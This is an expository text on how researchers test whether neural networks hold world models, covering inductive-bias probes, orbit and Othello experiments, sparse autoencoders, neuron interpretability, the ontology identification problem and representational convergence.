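If an engineer cannot tell from the activations whether the robot tracks the wall or its charging station, they can watch how it behaves in new situations. If it treats two situations alike whenever its distance from the wall is the same, and differently otherwise, its behaviour fits a model that records distance from the wall. This test needs no probe, so the engineer does not have to decide which readouts are simple, but they still have to decide which situations count as the same.

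### Two routes to the same corner

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as board games and street maps. In these worlds, what can happen next depends only on the current state, so two taxis that reach the same corner by different routes can make the same turns.

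Earlier studies often checked only whether a network's next prediction was legal. Vafa and colleagues show how weak this test can be, using a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without any record of the board, makes an illegal move only when it picks a full column. On a board with 1,000 rows, it predicts a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states.

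They therefore compared longer continuations, counting one as accepted if the network gave every step a probability above 1 per cent. Their compression score uses pairs of sequences that lead to the same state. A pair scores 1 if the network accepts the same continuations after both sequences, and 0 if it accepts a continuation after the first but not after the second. Their distinction scores use sequences that lead to different states. Recall is the share of real differences between the two sets of legal continuations that the network reproduces, and precision is the share of the differences the network shows that are real.

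The main experiment used turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan. Vafa and colleagues trained one transformer on shortest routes, one on shortest routes through a map with altered street lengths, and one on random routes.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe for current intersection | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
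| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

In the network trained on random routes, a linear probe identified the current intersection 99 per cent of the time, but half the pairs failed the compression test. The test is strict because one stray continuation is enough to fail a pair.

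Detours give a more practical measure. When the researchers replaced 10 per cent of the turns with other random legal turns, the network trained on shortest routes completed a valid route in 8 per cent of cases, down from 99 per cent without detours. The network trained on random routes completed one in 74 per cent of cases even when they replaced three quarters of the turns.

Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello-GPT and a similar network trained on championship games. Both networks did well on the older tests. Othello-GPT also did well on compression and distinction, but the championship network usually treated different openings differently even when they led to the same board.

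### The inductive bias probe

These scores concern the task a network was trained on. In a second paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues ask how a network approaches new tasks. When a few examples fit many rules, every learner must favour some rules over others, and this preference is its inductive bias. *Probing as Quantifying the Inductive Bias of Pre-trained Representations* (2021) had already proposed that probes of language models should measure this bias.

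For tasks with yes-or-no outputs, the procedure has five steps:

1. Postulate a state for every input. In Othello, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board.
2. Assign 0 or 1 to each state at random, and label 100 inputs with the values of their states.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these examples, which means continuing its training so that its weights adapt to the new task.
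4. Record the copy's predictions for other inputs.
5. Repeat with new random values, starting from the original network each time. Vafa and colleagues used 100 such datasets.

Let s(x) be the postulated state of input x, and m(x) the prediction of a copy fine-tuned on a randomly chosen dataset. The two scores are

R-IB = P( m(x) = m(x′) given that s(x) = s(x′) ),

D-IB = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′) given that s(x) ≠ s(x′) ).

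R-IB measures whether the network "respects" state by giving the same prediction for inputs in the same state. D-IB measures whether it "distinguishes" states by giving different predictions for inputs in different states.

Suppose the vacuum cleaner has taken four photographs, x₁ and x₂ in the kitchen and x₃ and x₄ in the hall. The lights were on for x₁ and x₃ and off for x₂ and x₄. The postulated state is the room. Each dataset contains only x₁, with the kitchen's random label a, and x₄, with the hall's random label b.

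| Learner | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by the room | a | a | b | b | 1 | 1/2 |
| Goes by the light | a | b | a | b | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Always answers 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flips a coin for each photograph | random | random | random | random | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The learner that goes by the light gives a and b to the two kitchen photographs, and also to the two hall photographs. Since a and b are equal half the time, R-IB is 1/2. Of the four pairs from different rooms, two (x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄) always agree, and the other two agree half the time. The average is 3/4, so D-IB is 1/4.

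The constant learner shows why both scores are necessary, because it respects every state perfectly but distinguishes none. The coin-flipping learner matches the ideal learner on D-IB, although its predictions don't depend on the room. The ideal learner scores only 1/2 on D-IB because the two rooms receive the same random label half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

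### Planetary orbits

The best-known application is to planetary motion. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of positions, each from a simulated system with one star and up to ten planets. Its predictions of held-out positions had an R² above 0.9999.

In Newton's mechanics, the state consists of the masses and the relative positions and velocities. The researchers fine-tuned the network on 100 small datasets whose outputs were linear functions of this state. Outputs were now numbers, so they replaced exact agreement with a measure based on the squared difference between two predictions, averaged over datasets:

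I(x, x′) = −E[ (m(x) − m(x′))² ].

The network's predictions were compared with those of an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

They also fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, with 1 per cent of the true forces as examples. It predicted the force vectors poorly. A nearest-neighbour method given the true states did well with the same sampling procedure, so the task was feasible.

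The test of the force's size used 10,000 simulated systems and a symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of "galaxies". One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not include distance, and another was sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The same search returned Newton's law all five times when applied to the oracle's predictions.

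Vafa and colleagues clearly did not find Newton's law in the transformer's predictions, but they go too far in concluding that it behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The samples were random draws of 1,000 points from one test set, and the same fine-tuned network made all the predictions. The five formulas more likely differ because no short formula fits those predictions well.

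A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so a network may be unable to work out the force from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two force values from each test system in the training data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and its inductive bias toward Newton's state was still poor.

### Positions on a line and Othello boards

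The other tests used the yes-or-no procedure. In the "lattice" task, an agent moves left, moves right or stays put on a line with five positions. The network's input is the sequence of moves, and the state is the agent's position. Vafa and colleagues compared transformers with networks that process a sequence by updating an internal memory at each step, namely RNNs, LSTMs and two versions of Mamba. In the table, the first number in each cell is for a network fine-tuned from random weights, and the second is for one that had already learned to predict the next move.

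| Network | Lattice, R-IB | Lattice, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.346 → 0.574 | 0.749 → 0.803 | 0.228 → 0.632 | 0.990 → 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.456 → 0.782 | 0.718 → 0.921 | 0.438 → 0.563 | 0.681 → 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.268 → 0.483 | 0.742 → 0.677 | 0.708 → 0.703 | 0.843 → 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.260 → 0.571 | 0.771 → 0.866 | 0.303 → 0.682 | 0.929 → 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.244 → 0.617 | 0.785 → 0.864 | 0.468 → 0.653 | 0.896 → 0.694 |

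On the lattice, pretraining raised R-IB for every network. In Othello, it lowered D-IB for every network and left the transformer's R-IB almost unchanged, even though the pretrained networks' top predictions were legal more than 99 per cent of the time. The untrained RNN had an R-IB of 0.228 and a D-IB of 0.990, similar to the coin-flipping learner's scores, so a high D-IB alone is not evidence that a network has learned the board.

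Vafa and colleagues claim that networks with better scores also learn other tasks better. They fine-tuned the networks to judge, for example, whether black or white had more discs. They correlated performance with the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB), but reported the correlations without their signs. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores of all ten networks gives the reported sizes for accuracy on the three tasks (0.48, 0.65 and 0.96), but all three are negative. The untrained RNN has by far the highest ratio, about 23, and one of the lowest accuracies. Leaving it out doesn't make any of the correlations positive.

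Pretraining helped with the new tasks. On the question of who had more discs, it raised the transformer's accuracy from 75.4 to 95.6 per cent, although the model's combined inductive bias score had fallen. These results don't support the claim that a higher ratio predicts better learning.

If the networks don't generalise based on the board itself, they may use something coarser, such as which moves are legal. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a Mamba network to output the whole board. When the predicted board was wrong, it often still had the same legal moves as the true board. They also calculated D-IB separately for different boards that allow the same moves and for boards that allow different moves. The transformer scored 0.458 on the first group and 0.625 on the second. The difference was statistically significant for all five networks, which suggests that they tend to group boards by their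 legal moves.

This tendency explains little of the low D-IB in Othello. The transformer scored 0.624 on all pairs of different boards, and excluding the pairs with the same legal moves raises this by only 0.001. The networks also do not rely on legal moves alone, since a network that did would score about 0 on those pairs.

### Equivalent notations and rival groupings

Probes of Othello-GPT gave very different scores when the pieces were labelled "black" and "white" than when they were labelled "mine" and "yours". Vafa and colleagues cite this result and argue that their method avoids the problem because it only checks whether two states are equal.

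They are right about R-IB and D-IB. Renaming the states cannot change either score, because it never changes which inputs share a state. In Othello, two positions that match in one vocabulary also match in the other, unless a player has passed.

The orbital version lacks this advantage because it depends on linear functions of the state and on distances between states. Once the masses are known, a planet's position and velocity determine the size, shape and orientation of its elliptical orbit and its place on the ellipse, and vice versa. But a linear function of the ellipse's parameters is generally not a linear function of position and velocity. An evaluator who described the state by the ellipse would therefore fine-tune the network on different tasks and compare it with a different oracle.

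Even R-IB and D-IB depend on how the evaluator groups inputs into states. In the example of the four photographs, the learner that goes by the light scores 1/2 and 1/4 when the state is the room. If the evaluator had chosen "light on" and "light off" as the states, the same predictions would score 1 and 1/2, the best possible result. The low scores show that the learner does not go by the room, not that it lacks a consistent way of grouping photographs. Vafa and colleagues accept that having to specify a world model is a limitation and call for methods that construct one from a network's behaviour.

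A network that predicts orbits accurately may be fitting a curve rather than calculating forces. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to predict positions on simulated ellipses. When a network could use the last 100 positions, linear probes recovered the parameters of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with an R² of about 0.9. When it could use only the last two, the R² was about 0.9 for the ellipse and 0.999 for the force. Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian, because it seems to fit a curve to the whole path, and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian network made more accurate predictions.

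Both descriptions are true of the orbits, so a test that assumes Newton's state could give a Keplerian network a low score even if the network places the planets correctly. However, Liu and colleagues did not show that Vafa and colleagues' network was Keplerian, and an R² of 0.9 means that each of their own networks also contained much of the other description.

Liu and colleagues found a different weakness in the network that Vafa and colleagues released. The network receives each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, and nothing in the input indicates which tokens stand for neighbouring places. A linear readout recovered the coordinates from the network's internal codes for these tokens with an R² of only about 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that the network cannot compute distances or forces without a good map. But its forecasts were extremely accurate, so later layers must recover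 positions more precisely than the linear readout did.

### Whether fine-tuning is a fair test

Fine-tuning changes the network that the evaluator wants to measure. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that it can destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbital experiment with a transformer of the same size and compared fine-tuning with a linear probe on the unchanged network. On 50 test sets outside the training range, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned network. A linear probe on the raw inputs reached 0.45, so the inputs alone do not explain the first probe's result.

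Internò and colleagues also looked for the cause. After fine-tuning, the neurons that had changed the most were less strongly correlated with the planet's speed and distance, but their correlation with mass was unaffected. Every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, whereas the original training data covered a wide range. They conclude that the network discarded information it did not need for this narrow dataset.

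Their evidence shows that a poor result after fine-tuning does not prove the original network lacked the information. The probe's advantage may be slightly inflated because they chose its layer by performance on the same 50 test sets. The complaint about star masses applies to Vafa and colleagues' solar-system experiment, but not to their larger one, where the stars' masses varied tenfold and the search still did not find Newton's law.

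Only the inductive bias probe tests whether the network generalises in terms of the force when it learns from a few examples. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* reports that even if a probe can decode a feature, a fine-tuned model may not use it when another feature is easier to extract. The transformer may therefore represent the forces but not tend to use them when it is fine-tuned.

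Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had failed to learn the dynamics of a simulated supernova. The average error in predicting energy was about 140 per cent with a linear probe but 18 per cent with full fine-tuning, presumably because the networks learned to predict energy during the fine-tuning itself.

The scores also depend on how much fine-tuning the evaluator does. When Vafa and colleagues increased the number of examples from 10 to 500, the Othello transformer's D-IB rose from 0.363 to 0.853 and its R-IB fell from 0.862 to 0.578. This fits their definition of a foundation model as a learning algorithm, but it means the scores measure a network together with a training procedure.

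Later work suggests that the model that forecasts best may not generalise best. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained several transformers on orbits, then fine-tuned them with 25 force labels per orbit. They scored the direction of the predicted forces by cosine similarity, where 1 is perfect. An ordinary transformer averaged 0.337. The highest average among the nine designs was 0.544, from a transformer that predicted positions relative to the star and had also learned to predict how its own activations would change. But a different design, with a component that compared pairs of bodies, made the best forecasts under normal conditions. The force results come from one training run per design.

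In other domains, probe accuracy does seem to predict later learning. Gupta and Leslie (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, trained transformers on Rubik's Cubes. With a fixed amount of fine-tuning, the accuracy of probes for the cube's state strongly predicted how much the networks gained from subsequent reinforcement learning.

A network may lose correct information about the present over a longer forecast. *RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that predict video-game frames and feed each prediction into the next. In one game, replacing a network's activations with those computed from the real frame raised the accuracy of the predicted terrain from 72.2 to 96.4 per cent. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0 per cent, compared with 61.3 per cent without the correction.

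### Scoring behaviour in altered environments

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents WorldTest, which is designed to compare people and AI systems, whose internal representations may have nothing in common. The participant first explores an environment without any reward and can reset it at will. The participant then enters an altered version with an explicit goal, and the score depends only on behaviour there. WorldTest uses neither probes nor a postulated grouping of the network's inputs.

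Formally, an "environment-level query" is a function q that assigns an answer to a whole environment M, such as whether one state is reachable from another. The evaluator turns the query into a test with a rule

τ(M, ξ) = (M′, R, H),

where ξ specifies the particular question, M′ is the altered environment, R is the scoring function and H is the number of steps allowed. A high score is supposed to correspond to a correct answer to q.

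Warrier and colleagues built 43 small grid worlds with three tasks each: filling in hidden parts of a final image, reporting when the world's rules have changed, and planning a series of actions to reach a target arrangement. The 517 human participants did substantially better than the five frontier models tested. Warrier and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how people and models explore and revise their beliefs.

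Unlike R-IB and D-IB, WorldTest does not penalise a participant for grouping situations in an unexpected way, as long as its actions succeed. A robot could store its location in any coordinates, or as a list of landmarks, and still plan a route. The score therefore depends much less on a description of the participant's internal states.

The queries still depend on a description, because somebody has to choose the possible answers, which part of the image to hide, which arrangement is the target and which outcomes R rewards. In the change-detection task, the correct answer is the first time step at which the observations differ from those the original rules would have produced, so it depends on what the observations record. If the rules change an object's weight but no coloured square on the grid ever looks different, there is no time step for the participant to report. If the evaluator displayed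 weights, the same change in the same environment would have a correct answer.

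## Taking the description from the network itself

Probes and generalisation tests both start with states that an evaluator has chosen. An alternative is to look first for the variables the network uses and interpret them afterwards. If the search always led to the same variables, nobody would have to choose a description.

Individual neurons are the obvious candidates, but for several years most researchers thought them unsuitable. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic (2023) cited a neuron in an image network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was "superposition", the idea that a network with more features than neurons stores the features in overlapping combinations of neurons. Sparse autoencoders are supposed to separate those combinations.

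### The two maps of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to reproduce the activations of the first. Its encoder turns the activations x into a list of feature values f, and its decoder turns f into an approximation x̂ of the original activations:

f = σ(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂f + b₂.

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants, and σ is a function that sets most values to zero and leaves none negative. Each column of W₂ is a direction in activation space, so the decoder rebuilds the activations by adding a few of these directions in different amounts.

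Training minimises a loss with two main terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f).

The reconstruction term, ‖x − x̂‖², is the squared distance between the activations and their approximation. The sparsity term, S(f), grows as the features become more active and may be the sum of their values. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. A popular variant, TopK, drops the sparsity term and keeps only the k largest feature values for each input.

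The autoencoder's loss has no terms for rooms, words or board squares, so the method needs no labels. But whoever trains it has to choose how many features it can have and how many can be active at once.

### How a feature gets its name

The features of a trained autoencoder have numbers but no names. To name one, researchers collect inputs that activate it, and a person or a language model describes what those inputs have in common. They then score the description by how well it predicts the feature's activity. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) used a detection test, in which a model had to tell from the description which text passages activated the feature, given 100 that did and 100 that did not. The average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the descriptions scored above 0.8. Other tests also score how well the description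 predicts the strength of the activity. *NeuronScope* (2026), for example, revises descriptions of neurons using their activations and scores the result by correlation.

This step brings a description back. Suppose a feature of the vacuum cleaner's network is active whenever the robot is in the kitchen, the only room with a tiled floor. "Kitchen" and "tiled floor" will both get a perfect score as descriptions of that feature.

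The score also differs from a probe's accuracy because it measures errors in the description, not in the network. Suppose glare sometimes activates the same feature in the hall. An engineer who has labelled the images "kitchen" and "hall" will count this against the network. In the detection test, it lowers the description's score, and "kitchen, or hall with glare" would score higher. Widening the description in this way can remove every error, as with the brain area that responds to face-like outlets. The engineer has to keep "kitchen" as a label to call the activity in the hall a mistake.

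### Autoencoders of different sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether the features come from the network itself, even if people name them. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and "atomic", meaning that the units can't be broken into smaller ones. They trained eight autoencoders, with between 768 and 98,304 features each, on the same layer of GPT-2, a small language model.

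To compare autoencoders of two sizes, they moved features from the larger one into the smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. Adding features that resembled nothing in the smaller autoencoder usually reduced the error, so its list of features was incomplete. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure".

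Other features in the larger autoencoders carried the same information as those in the smaller ones but divided it differently. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. An autoencoder with six features can have one for each of three colours and one for each of three shapes, so a blue square activates two. With nine features, it can have one for every combination of colour and shape, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity term favours the nine features, although they carry no new information.

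They then trained a further autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of one of the larger autoencoders. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that many features are composite, but the parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation among the directions. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to choose the autoencoder size that suits their task, much as people who map Mars are advised to choose terrain classes that suit theirs.

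### Autoencoders with different random seeds

Researchers choose an autoencoder's size, but its training starts from random values. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only these starting values. They matched the features of one autoencoder with those of the other to make the matched features as similar as possible, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both matched to the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two autoencoders shared 42 per cent of their 32,768 features for Pythia-160M, a small model, and 30 per cent of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B.

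Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. After nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of a typical autoencoder's features still appeared in none of the others. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a list of what the model "truly" uses.

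In a larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found less instability. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, though their test was easier to pass because it compared only decoder directions. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent. The proportions of stable and unstable features depended on the type of autoencoder. The table compares types with similar numbers of active features. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces.

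| Type of autoencoder | Average active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity term | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Removing unstable features also did less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features. Descriptions of unstable features tended to mention fragments of words and punctuation. The individual directions changed from run to run, but together they filled nearly the same region of activation space, so the runs apparently differed in the axes they used for that region.

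In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) expect such differences wherever a network stores a concept along a curve. For example, Karkada and colleagues found a circle of months in language models. An autoencoder with four features for that circle could centre them on January, April, July and October, or on February, May, August and November. If the circle is regular and all months are equally common, both choices have the same loss. Bhalla and colleagues suggest looking for groups of features that cover a whole curve, which would make the circle the unit of description.

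Another reply is that researchers can improve the agreement between runs. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) reports a consistency score of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders with suitable design choices, and recommends that researchers measure consistency routinely. The score is the average similarity of matched features, not the percentage of features shared. Gerasimov and colleagues built autoencoders from the features that recurred most often across runs. After some further training, these autoencoders reconstructed the activations almost as well as ordinary ones.

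Checking whether features recur across training runs can reveal failures that their descriptions would hide. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, some features still got descriptions with high scores, but few of them recurred. Recurrence doesn't make the features canonical, though, because all the runs used the same size and sparsity. A hundred autoencoders with nine features each might all find "blue square", while a hundred with six might all find "blue" and "square", and both lists would describe the shape correctly.

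A direction also may not have a single meaning. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one direction that steered a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths when added to its activations. Hewitt searched for a direction with this property, so the meanings of ordinary features may be more consistent, but a name that fits a direction at one strength may not fit it at another.

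### Single neurons again

Neurons have a clear advantage over autoencoder features because they come with the network, so two people studying it start from the same list. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are also as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had abandoned neurons too soon. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find some of the early examples of confusing neurons and now calls those examples errors.

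Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", and estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

The number of jobs a neuron has depends on how one counts them. One neuron responds to the Titanic, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An auditor who looks only at strong activations will find one job, but one who includes weak activations has to decide whether steam engines belong to it. The auditing tool also listed unrelated jobs for this neuron, because it used only the preceding text and didn't account for the neuron often detecting that "boat" came next. Cammarata says the count varies with the threshold for weak activations and with what one views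 as "one thing", such as whether similar idioms in two languages count once or twice. Cammarata cares more about why things share a neuron, and thinks they are usually related. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". People can recognise this as a sensible progression, but a rule that defined jobs by spelling would count at least two.

In Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe neurons in a related model. A judge model then used the descriptions to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text, with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text is an easy contrast, so a description can pass this test without being precise. If a neuron in an image model responded to tiles, for example, the description "kitchen" could still distinguish the photographs that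 activated it from random photographs of the house. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that whether a neuron has one meaning can depend on what counts as a single concept, and they prefer to group its activity by its role in the network's computation.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, looks at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. One neuron in Llama 3.1 responds to questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John" (the program is called John the Ripper), but an automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. The input and output descriptions are both accurate, but the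 neuron appears to have two unrelated jobs only when it is described by its inputs.

Even with a perfect dictionary of neurons, an engineer who wants to know whether a model represents a particular fact has to search many neurons, and needs a description of the fact to do so. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each word or word fragment if their loss may rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the number grew from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected, without using labelled examples, neurons that detect harmful text. They still needed the concept of harm, and they needed labels to find out that the neurons usually did less well than trained classifiers.

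### Finding diamonds in an unfamiliar model

This difficulty is a case of the ontology identification problem, which is to find a human concept inside a system that may divide up the world differently. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* illustrates it with an imaginary AI meant to make as much diamond as possible. The amount of diamond seems easy to define as the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms.

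Suppose the AI considers every computer program that might predict the images from its webcam, and keeps those that predict best. The programmers know what such a program's output means, because it has to match the webcam images, but they don't know what anything else in the program means. The program may contain a model of the world that is accurate to the atom, but there is no general rule for calculating the number of diamonds from its internal states.

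Suppose the programmers avoid this by fixing the format. They know about atoms but not about nuclei, so they allow only models made of indivisible atoms, in which the number 6 marks a carbon atom and a list gives the atoms bound to it. Counting diamond is then easy. But the real world contains no indivisible carbon atoms. When experiments reveal nuclei, the AI cannot adopt nuclear physics, because its format cannot represent it. The simplest explanation the AI can express is that a gigantic computer made of indivisible atoms is simulating nuclear physics and feeding the results to its webcam. The AI would then try to make diamonds in the world outside that simulation.

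A person would redefine a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and its electrons, and carry on. According to Arbital, nobody has a general formula for doing this, and the problem will probably arise long before an AI discovers new physics, since an AI may find a more efficient way to represent diamonds. The Othello networks that seemed to group boards by their legal moves may be a small example.

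### Two rules that fit every label

Labelled examples cannot fully solve the problem. Let D be the set of labelled cases, and let the rules φ₁ and φ₂ be two modelling functions such that

φ₁(w) = φ₂(w) for every w in D, but φ₁(v) ≠ φ₂(v) for some new case v.

Both rules fit all the labels, so a probe that reproduces every label gives no reason to prefer either rule. If ten cases with yes-or-no answers are still unlabelled, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sets of answers to them fit the existing labels. Labelling one more case halves this number, but the robot or the AI will keep meeting new cases.

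Arbital's discussion of carbon-14 gives an example. Ordinary carbon-12 has six protons and six neutrons, while carbon-14 has two more neutrons but forms the same chemical bonds. Suppose every labelled diamond is made of carbon-12. A rule that counts atoms with six protons and a rule that counts only atoms with six protons and six neutrons will agree on every label, but in a diamond made of carbon-14, the first will count every atom and the second will count none.

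Researchers can look inside the AI to learn which rule a variable follows, but not which rule the people who wrote the labels had in mind. For example, if researchers find a variable that counts carbon atoms, they can test whether it also counts carbon-14.

Choosing between the rules requires a further assumption. One option is to assume that people mean the simplest rule that fits. In a vocabulary of protons and neutrons, "six protons" is shorter than "six protons and six neutrons". But in a vocabulary with a separate word for each kind of nucleus, "carbon-12" is one word and "carbon" is a list, so which rule is simplest depends on the vocabulary somebody chooses. Another option is to assume that new cases will resemble the labelled ones. If nobody ever makes a carbon-14 diamond, for example, the choice of rule doesn't matter. This assumption is often reasonable for a vacuum cleaner that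 stays in one house, but much less so for an AI that revises its theory of physics.

Arbital considers the stronger assumption that programmers could restrict the AI to a rich language of causes and categories in which the best explanation of its observations already contains a category for diamond. People could read this language and look up the category. This would make the search feasible, but it requires building the description into the AI beforehand and assuming that the world is simplest to explain in those terms. The programmers would also have to identify the right category, perhaps as the cause of pictures of diamonds, and the AI could ask them about doubtful cases.

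Asking the programmers about carbon-14 works if they have a view on it, and that view may depend on what they want the diamonds for. A jeweller might accept a carbon-14 diamond because its atoms form the same bonds, while someone who needs a non-radioactive stone would refuse it.

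## Comparing structures instead of labels

The jeweller and the buyer who wants a non-radioactive stone disagree about which objects a label covers. Some researchers hope to avoid such disputes by comparing relations instead of labels. On this proposal, a representation is accurate if the relations among its states match the relations among the things it represents. Philosophers call such a match a structural correspondence. For example, an unlabelled map of a house can still have the right shape, because points that are close on the map stand for places that are close in the house.

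In practice, researchers mostly compare one network with another, because the activations of both are lists of numbers.

### Overlap of nearest neighbours

Suppose two vacuum cleaners, one with a camera and the other with a microphone, visit the same five spots in a house. Each has a network with a single activation, to keep the arithmetic short. For each spot, the evaluator lists the two other spots whose activations are closest to it in each network, then counts how many spots appear on both lists.

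| Spot | Camera network | Its two nearest | Microphone network | Its two nearest | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa | 0 | Table, shelf | 0 | Table, shelf | 2 of 2 |
| Table | 1 | Sofa, shelf | 2 | Sofa, shelf | 2 of 2 |
| Shelf | 3 | Table, sofa | 7 | Sink, oven | 0 of 2 |
| Sink | 10 | Oven, shelf | 8 | Shelf, oven | 2 of 2 |
| Oven | 12 | Sink, shelf | 11 | Sink, shelf | 2 of 2 |

The average share is 0.8. With n inputs and k neighbours each, the general formula is

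s = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k,

where N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the sets of neighbours of input i in the two networks.

Two unrelated networks would still score above zero by chance. Each neighbour on one list has a k/(n − 1) chance of being on the other, so the expected score is 0.5 in this example and about 0.01 with 1,024 inputs and ten neighbours.

The formula contains no labels, but the evaluator still has to know which camera reading goes with which microphone reading. A high score also shows only that the two networks agree, and they could share a mistake. Even a comparison with the house itself could miss an error like that of the robot whose lens swaps left and right, because mirroring a map doesn't change its distances.

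### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, images and text are the shadows, and the networks supposedly recover the world that produces them. The paper relates the idea to convergent realism, the view that science is converging on the truth.

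"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models by how much their nearest neighbours overlapped on photographs of places. Models that did well on a range of other visual tasks resembled one another more than weak models did. The paper also compared vision models with language models, using the vision models' neighbours among pictures from Wikipedia and the language models' neighbours among the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models. Language models with more overlap also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

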